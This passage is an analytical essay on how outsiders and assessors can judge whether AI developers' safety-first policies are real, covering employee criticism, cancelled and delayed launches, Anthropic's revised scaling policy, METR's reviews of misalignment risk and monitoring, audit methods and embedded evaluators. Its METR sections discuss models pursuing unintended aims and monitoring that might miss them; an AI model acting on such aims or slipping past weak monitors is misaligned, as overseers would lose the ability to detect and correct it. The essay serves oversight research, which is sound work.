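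The number of public critics, like a count of reported hazards, depends partly on how willing people are to speak. Suppose a developer has 4,000 employees, 5% of them think its culture is dangerous, and one in ten of those speaks publicly. Outsiders would hear from 20 critics. They would also hear from 20 if half the employees thought the culture was dangerous but only one in a hundred of those spoke publicly. An anonymous survey could distinguish these cases if most employees answered it.

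Current and former employees are both self-selected groups. Those who stay may be more satisfied, but they also have salaries and shares to protect, and those who leave may be unusually alarmed or just freer to talk. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) describes online critics who want anyone resigning on grounds of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. The request is fair, but the answer would be ambiguous, because a former employee who still holds shares is risking their own money by speaking out, while one who has sold them has less to lose by being candid.

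Current employees have spoken out in larger numbers about the industry as a whole. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

Someone can trust her own employer and still want governments to slow the whole industry, so the letter's 1,100 signatures are not necessarily complaints about safety culture. She may even think her employer would slow down if its competitors did. The large number of signatures might also be a good sign, since people in a frightened workplace would be less willing to sign. But signing with 1,100 others is much safer than being the only person in a meeting to oppose a launch, and company leaders could support the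 letter's request. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown that September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed him.

The letter is better evidence about the pressure on these companies. The many insiders who think governments need to help set the pace probably doubt that one company's good intentions are enough. Robinson placed more of the responsibility on the companies' own habits. Both can be right, because competition gives a company a reason to hurry and its culture affects what it neglects when it does.

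### A cancelled launch and a delayed training run

A company's behaviour when safety conflicts with its other interests is harder to fake than a policy. In the week Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed the company's own safety tests, as Constantin notes.

On a favourable reading, the tests had real authority, because OpenAI had a commercial reason to release the model and did not. Effective challenge is supposed to produce this result, and the decision is also an example of the restraint that the company's spokesperson described.

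A sceptic could argue that many companies without a strong safety culture would have made the same decision, because the public already knew about the Hugging Face hack and releasing a model that had failed its tests would have invited lawsuits and bad publicity. The commercial cost may also have been modest, since the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was reviewing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November. But if OpenAI used the time to fix the faults, the short delay is no reason for criticism.

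An example with invented numbers illustrates how much such a decision should change an outsider's mind. Suppose that a developer with a safety-first culture would hold back 90% of models that failed their tests, and a developer without one would hold back 60%, mostly to protect its reputation. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that OpenAI had a safety-first culture should raise it only to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%. If the company had released the model anyway, the chance should fall to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 20%. A release after a failed test would therefore be stronger evidence about the company's culture than a cancellation, but a company is much less likely to announce such a release.

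Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay training its next model is stronger evidence in one respect, because no failed test forced it. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Amodei announced that the company had postponed the main training run by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make AI more capable.

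A six-week delay is a significant setback for a company in a close race, and Anthropic accepted it without a regulator's order. But Amodei announced the delay in an essay arguing for new laws, so it also helped his political case. Smaller-scale research continues, and Anthropic alone decides when the work on security and alignment is good enough. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

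That estimate is a good reason to doubt that the delay makes the world much safer. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic's culture, because a company can make a real sacrifice that has little effect on the industry. Who could have caused the delay is more relevant to culture, but the announcement doesn't make this clear. A decision by the chief executive alone would show his priorities, but the delay would be much stronger evidence about the organisation if a security engineer's objection would have been enough to stop the run.

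### Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the old version, it promised to pause the training of more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. The new version, the policy's third, dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what its competitors did. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with changes at xAI and Google DeepMind, which had loosened their frameworks without clear explanations, whereas Anthropic published its reasons at length.

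Supporters of the change can argue that rigid promises distort judgement. If judging a model dangerous automatically halts the company's work, the people who assess it are under pressure not to do so. With more flexibility, they may be able to describe the danger honestly. The old promise was also less firm than it looked, because Anthropic had reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a competitor built an equally dangerous model without them, on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

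The sceptical view is that a promise to pause is useful mainly because it binds a company when pausing would hurt it. If the company can withdraw the promise as competition intensifies, employees and regulators cannot rely on it. Publishing the reasons lets outsiders criticise them but gives no one the power to block the change. Anthropic has not always explained its changes, either. Stelling and colleagues note that in 2025 it relaxed part of its standard for protecting models from insiders one week before releasing Claude Opus 4, which had to meet that standard. They found the justification lacking.

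Read alone, Anthropic's February policy suggested that the company had become less willing to pause, yet it delayed a training run that November. A score based on documents can therefore fall shortly before a company behaves more cautiously. The old promise still had some value, because it might have required a pause at the worst commercial moment, whereas a company that pauses by choice can pick a convenient time.

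### What METR learned from withheld material

On 20 October 2026, METR, the research group that had examined OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face hack, published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR's agreement is therefore weak evidence of a safety culture, because a developer whose models are safe mainly because of their limited capabilities has not shown that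 it can manage more capable ones safely.

METR's reviewers had seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of the report, and these led METR to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, such as keeping attackers from learning where monitoring fails. But readers of the public report could not have corrected for the missing examples, even if every published sentence was accurate.

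The review also reflects well on Anthropic, which let outsiders see unflattering material and publish their criticism. In SaferAI's study, all 12 companies, including Anthropic, had scored 0% on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. In this case Anthropic did more than its framework required, but its monitoring looked worse to reviewers with inside access than it had from outside.

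Anthropic had the highest overall score for its framework, but METR needed access to withheld examples to find a weakness in how the company monitors its own models. One review cannot establish that private evidence is usually worse than public evidence, and other developers may have better monitoring than they disclose. METR also assessed a case for the safety of certain models and did not examine whether engineers feel free to object to a launch.

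## How could an organisation test whether its safety-first policies are real?

METR found a weakness in Anthropic's monitoring because it had access to non-public examples. Anyone testing a company's risk culture needs similar access to records of past decisions and to the people who took part in them. For each policy, they need to find out what would have happened without it.

### Evidence for each of the Playbook's actions

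The table takes the five actions that NIST's Playbook suggests for Govern 4.1. NIST supplies only the left-hand column.

| Suggested action | Document that shows adoption | Behavioural evidence of use | Sign that policy and practice have parted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight functions from the start of design | A procedure that puts legal, compliance and risk staff on every project | Dated comments from these staff before the main design choices, and designs that changed as a result | Risk staff first appear in the records a week before launch |
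| Effective challenge | A review policy | The share of reviews that changed, delayed or stopped a project | A year of approvals without one change |
| Incentives for a safety-first mindset | A clause in the bonus or promotion rules | The later pay and promotion of people who delayed a launch for a sound safety reason | People who caused delays fall behind colleagues with similar records |
| Whistleblower protections | A policy and a reporting channel | Time taken to reply, what the company fixed, and what happened to the people who reported | People who reported lose duties or leave sooner than their colleagues |
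| Harm prevention throughout the lifecycle | A statement of principle and a risk form for each stage | Risk forms that staff revise after tests and incidents, and features they withdraw | Staff copy the same risk text from one project to the next |

A sign in the right-hand column is a reason to investigate, but it may have an innocent explanation. Some entries will also be based on very few cases. If only two people delayed a launch last year, whether they were promoted is weak evidence, and an assessor would learn more from the reasons managers gave in those two people's performance reviews. The company can follow what happened to people who reported a concern only if they gave their names. It should follow them through at least one pay round, because retaliation can take the form of a poor review months later.

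A company too small for a full assessment can still check whether people who raise concerns about AI are taken seriously. A checklist from Airia, a software vendor, recommends "looking at what happened the last time someone did it" instead of asking staff whether they would feel comfortable doing so.

### The order of an assessment

The assessor starts by choosing four or five recent decisions from a full list of the year's launches, training runs and security exceptions, including projects that the company abandoned. The assessor should pick some at random and others because safety and the schedule probably conflicted, such as a launch in the same week as a competitor's. If managers choose instead, they will probably offer the decisions they are proudest of. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) calls one version of this mistake "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor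 establishes that a company controls its best-known product well but misses a riskier system elsewhere, such as an internal tool with broader permissions.

Next, the assessor uses test results, messages, drafts and minutes to reconstruct who knew what, and when. Suppose that on Monday a tester records that a model gave dangerous instructions in 3 of 200 attempts. On Wednesday, the summary for the launch committee lists "no significant issues", and on Friday the committee approves the launch. An assessor who read only the minutes would think the committee had carefully reviewed favourable evidence. With the full timeline, the assessor can trace the omission to Wednesday, when somebody decided that the committee did not need to know about the three failures. The timeline is best put together before any interviews, because people who know that a launch went well may have forgotten their doubts.

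The assessor then interviews people below management, beginning with the tester. The assessor asks her what she found, whom she told and what they did. She may say that the failures were trivial and that she agreed with the summary, or that her manager told her to leave them out. The assessor should choose the interviewees and speak to enough people that managers cannot work out who said what.

A survey should come after the interviews, because they will have shown which questions are worth asking. One question should be about conduct, such as whether the person had a safety concern in the past year and did not raise it. The assessor should report results by team, and check that a team's members broadly agree before averaging their answers.

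The assessor can also file two or three invented concerns through the company's reporting channel, much as Soltes tested hotlines from outside. A board member should authorise the test, and the concerns should not accuse a real person. The assessor records how long a reply takes, whether the concern reaches someone who can act on it, and whether anyone tries to identify the sender. The test is best run some weeks after the interviews, because the people who run the channel will handle reports more carefully than usual while assessors are in the building. The company should announce beforehand that such tests happen and that staff must treat every report as real. Otherwise employees may feel tricked, and a manager could dismiss a real warning as a test.

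Finally, the assessor compares the results and reports to someone outside the line of command, such as a committee of outside directors. The executive responsible for launches should be able to correct factual errors but not edit the conclusions. The committee should ask for a written answer to each finding, with a date. Employees who took part should see a summary, or they may conclude that speaking candidly was pointless.

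### An invented developer with 400 employees

An invented AI developer has 400 employees and every document in the table. Its latest survey had a mean score of 4.2 out of 5 and a response rate of 55%. Employees filed six concerns in the past year, and the company answered two of them within 30 days. Its launch committee held 12 reviews and changed no launch.

The survey's mean score of 4.2 comes from the 220 people who responded. The other 180 may have been busy, or they may have doubted that the survey was anonymous or would change anything. The company-wide mean would be 4.0, which is still good, if they had averaged 3.8, but only 3.4 if they had averaged 2.5. The mean could also hide one unhappy team, since it would still be 4.2 if 20 safety testers averaged 2.2 and the other 200 respondents averaged 4.4.

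The organisation could next break down the scores and response rates by team. An outside firm could also put a few of the questions to 40 randomly chosen employees and give them working time to answer, so that nearly all of them reply. If answers typically vary by about one point, the average score would be accurate to within roughly 0.3 points, and missing replies would distort it much less.

If 400 people report six concerns, engineers may be raising most problems in meetings and fixing them there, or they may be afraid or have given up. An assessor can't tell which from the number of reports alone. The assessor should list the safety problems that testers, customers or outsiders found during the year, then ask who already knew about each one and whether they had told anybody.

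The slow replies are harder to excuse. If the company normally answered 80% of concerns on time, the chance of it answering two or fewer out of six on time would be below 2%, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. A difficult investigation can take more than 30 days, though, and the company may have acknowledged all six concerns promptly and kept people informed. The assessor should read the six files. If the two quick answers were about expenses and a broken door lock, and the four slow ones were about model safety, the channel is failing at its main purpose.

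The 12 unchanged launches may mean that engineers solve problems before the committee meets, perhaps because they know it is strict. Or the committee may approve whatever it receives. If a working review process would change one launch in five, there is about a 7% chance of 12 reviews in a row without a change. If it would change one in ten, the chance is 28%, so the record is suspicious but far from conclusive. The assessor should compare the first draft of each launch plan with the version the committee approved. If three launches were delayed by two weeks because safety staff wanted fixes, effective challenge is happening before the stage at which the company records it. If no plan changed at any stage, and two models were released with unresolved objections in the test log, the review policy probably has little effect on launches.

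Employees may have learned that objections do not affect launches, and so ignore the survey and rarely report anything. That could account for all four figures. Few formal concerns and unchanged launches could also mean that the company settles problems early and informally, but that would not explain the slow replies to people who did use the channel. The four slow cases are therefore the best place to start, and reading the files might take a day.

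### How managers could game the indicators

The developer could improve all these figures without making a launch safer. The launch committee could ask for a reworded warning in every other review, which would raise its share of changed launches from 0% to 50%. A team could put an obvious flaw in its proposal for reviewers to remove. Whoever runs the reporting channel could send a standard reply on day 29 and close the case, or learn to recognise test concerns and answer those quickly. Managers could coach interviewees, discuss objections by phone to avoid leaving a record, and hold the survey just after a bonus.

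Several indicators are harder to game than one because a trick that improves one indicator often leaves traces in another. If a team claims it made a product safer before launch, an assessor who reconstructs the launch will see that only a warning label changed. People who reported a problem and received a standard reply can say whether anyone fixed it. If managers moved an argument to the phone, the written record will have a gap just before an important decision, and several people will remember the call.

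Several indicators are harder to fake than one if different people control the evidence. Suppose an organisation has a 50% chance of successfully faking each of four indicators. If different people would have to fake each one independently, the chance of faking all four is about 6%. If a single executive runs the launch committee, the reporting channel and the survey, and can also coach the interviewees, the chance could be close to 50%, because the same cover story would work for all four. An outside firm should therefore run the survey, a board committee should hold the records of concerns, and launch histories should come straight from the engineering systems.

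Assessors can also leave some of their measures unannounced. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define their own metrics and criteria, rather than only validate the approach a company has already chosen. A determined company could still prepare, but keeping fake evidence consistent across teams may eventually take more work than delaying an occasional launch.

### Who could carry out the assessment

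Internal auditors know the company's systems, can easily read its records and are there all year. But they lack independence, since the people they assess can influence their pay and careers even when the auditors formally report to the board. They may also lack the expertise to judge whether a tester's warning about a model was sound.

An outside assessor can bring expertise and compare several companies, but has no power to demand evidence. Brundage and colleagues note that AI evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. An assessor who writes a harsh report may not be invited back.

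A regulator with legal powers can investigate without being invited, but it may lack people who understand how a frontier developer works, and employees may be less frank with an official who can fine their employer. The EU's AI Office can demand information from developers, but it lacks the Dutch central bank's long experience of examining how boards behave. A reasonable division of labour would have internal auditors collect evidence throughout the year, an outside assessor repeat a sample of their work, and a regulator hold the right to see both sets of files.

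### Audits of AI developers so far

Organisational safety audits are uncommon in AI. Brundage and colleagues reviewed outside assessments as of December 2025 and found that evaluators concentrated on what models can do and seldom examined safety culture. They propose four levels of audit, which differ in how much the auditor has to trust the company.

At the lowest level, an audit lasts from a few weeks to a few months, and the auditor mostly accepts what the company says. It can reveal glaring gaps between the company's stated policies and its documentation, but it can't show whether staff do what the documentation says, so it could not answer the question about the invented developer. At the next level, auditors spend months reading release checklists, escalation logs and decision records, and interview staff about how the company makes decisions in practice. This can expose a gap between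 policy and practice in the areas they sample, if the company is not actively deceiving them. Auditors assess safety culture across the whole company only at the third level, where they stay for years and may examine anything. Brundage and colleagues considered the top two levels not yet feasible.

They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that the lowest level costs $300,000 to $600,000 and the next level $1 million or more. For a developer with 400 employees, the second level would cost at least $2,500 per employee. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies and could benefit from more demand for audits, but their account of the gaps may still be right.

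The attempts in 2026 came closer to examining whole companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from AI agents that developers use internally, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of an Anthropic risk report and expected Anthropic to change the public report in line with the updated one. Changing a report after criticism is modest behavioural evidence that a company listens.

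Access has varied greatly between reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) relied solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A culture assessor could include the threshold judgement among the decisions to reconstruct, and find out whether anyone inside Anthropic had argued that the models had crossed it and how the company responded.

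On 15 October, a few days before the first of these two reviews came out, Anthropic announced that it had begun letting evaluators work inside the company. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues who work on risk. It does not pay METR and cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

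The consultancy Accenture is also providing evaluators to Anthropic. They will be able to follow decisions about how the company builds and releases models, speak directly to employees and check whether it keeps its safety commitments, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That access would allow most steps of a culture assessment, but the work Anthropic lists for the partnership is mainly testing models and safeguards. There are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

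One weakness of the Accenture arrangement is its funding. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need independence, which includes holding no shares in the company they evaluate. Yet Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, which gives Accenture a strong reason to keep the relationship friendly.

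Anthropic compares its evaluators with the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. But a bank has to accept its examiners, while Anthropic invited its evaluators and can presumably end the arrangement. IT之家 reports that critics point to possible conflicts of interest and want stronger government regulation. As of mid-October, OpenAI had not announced plans for evaluators of its own.

Embedded evaluators will also learn about culture only if employees talk to them. Anthropic's encouragement should help, but OpenAI's dismissal of METR's technical contact may have made staff at other developers wary too.
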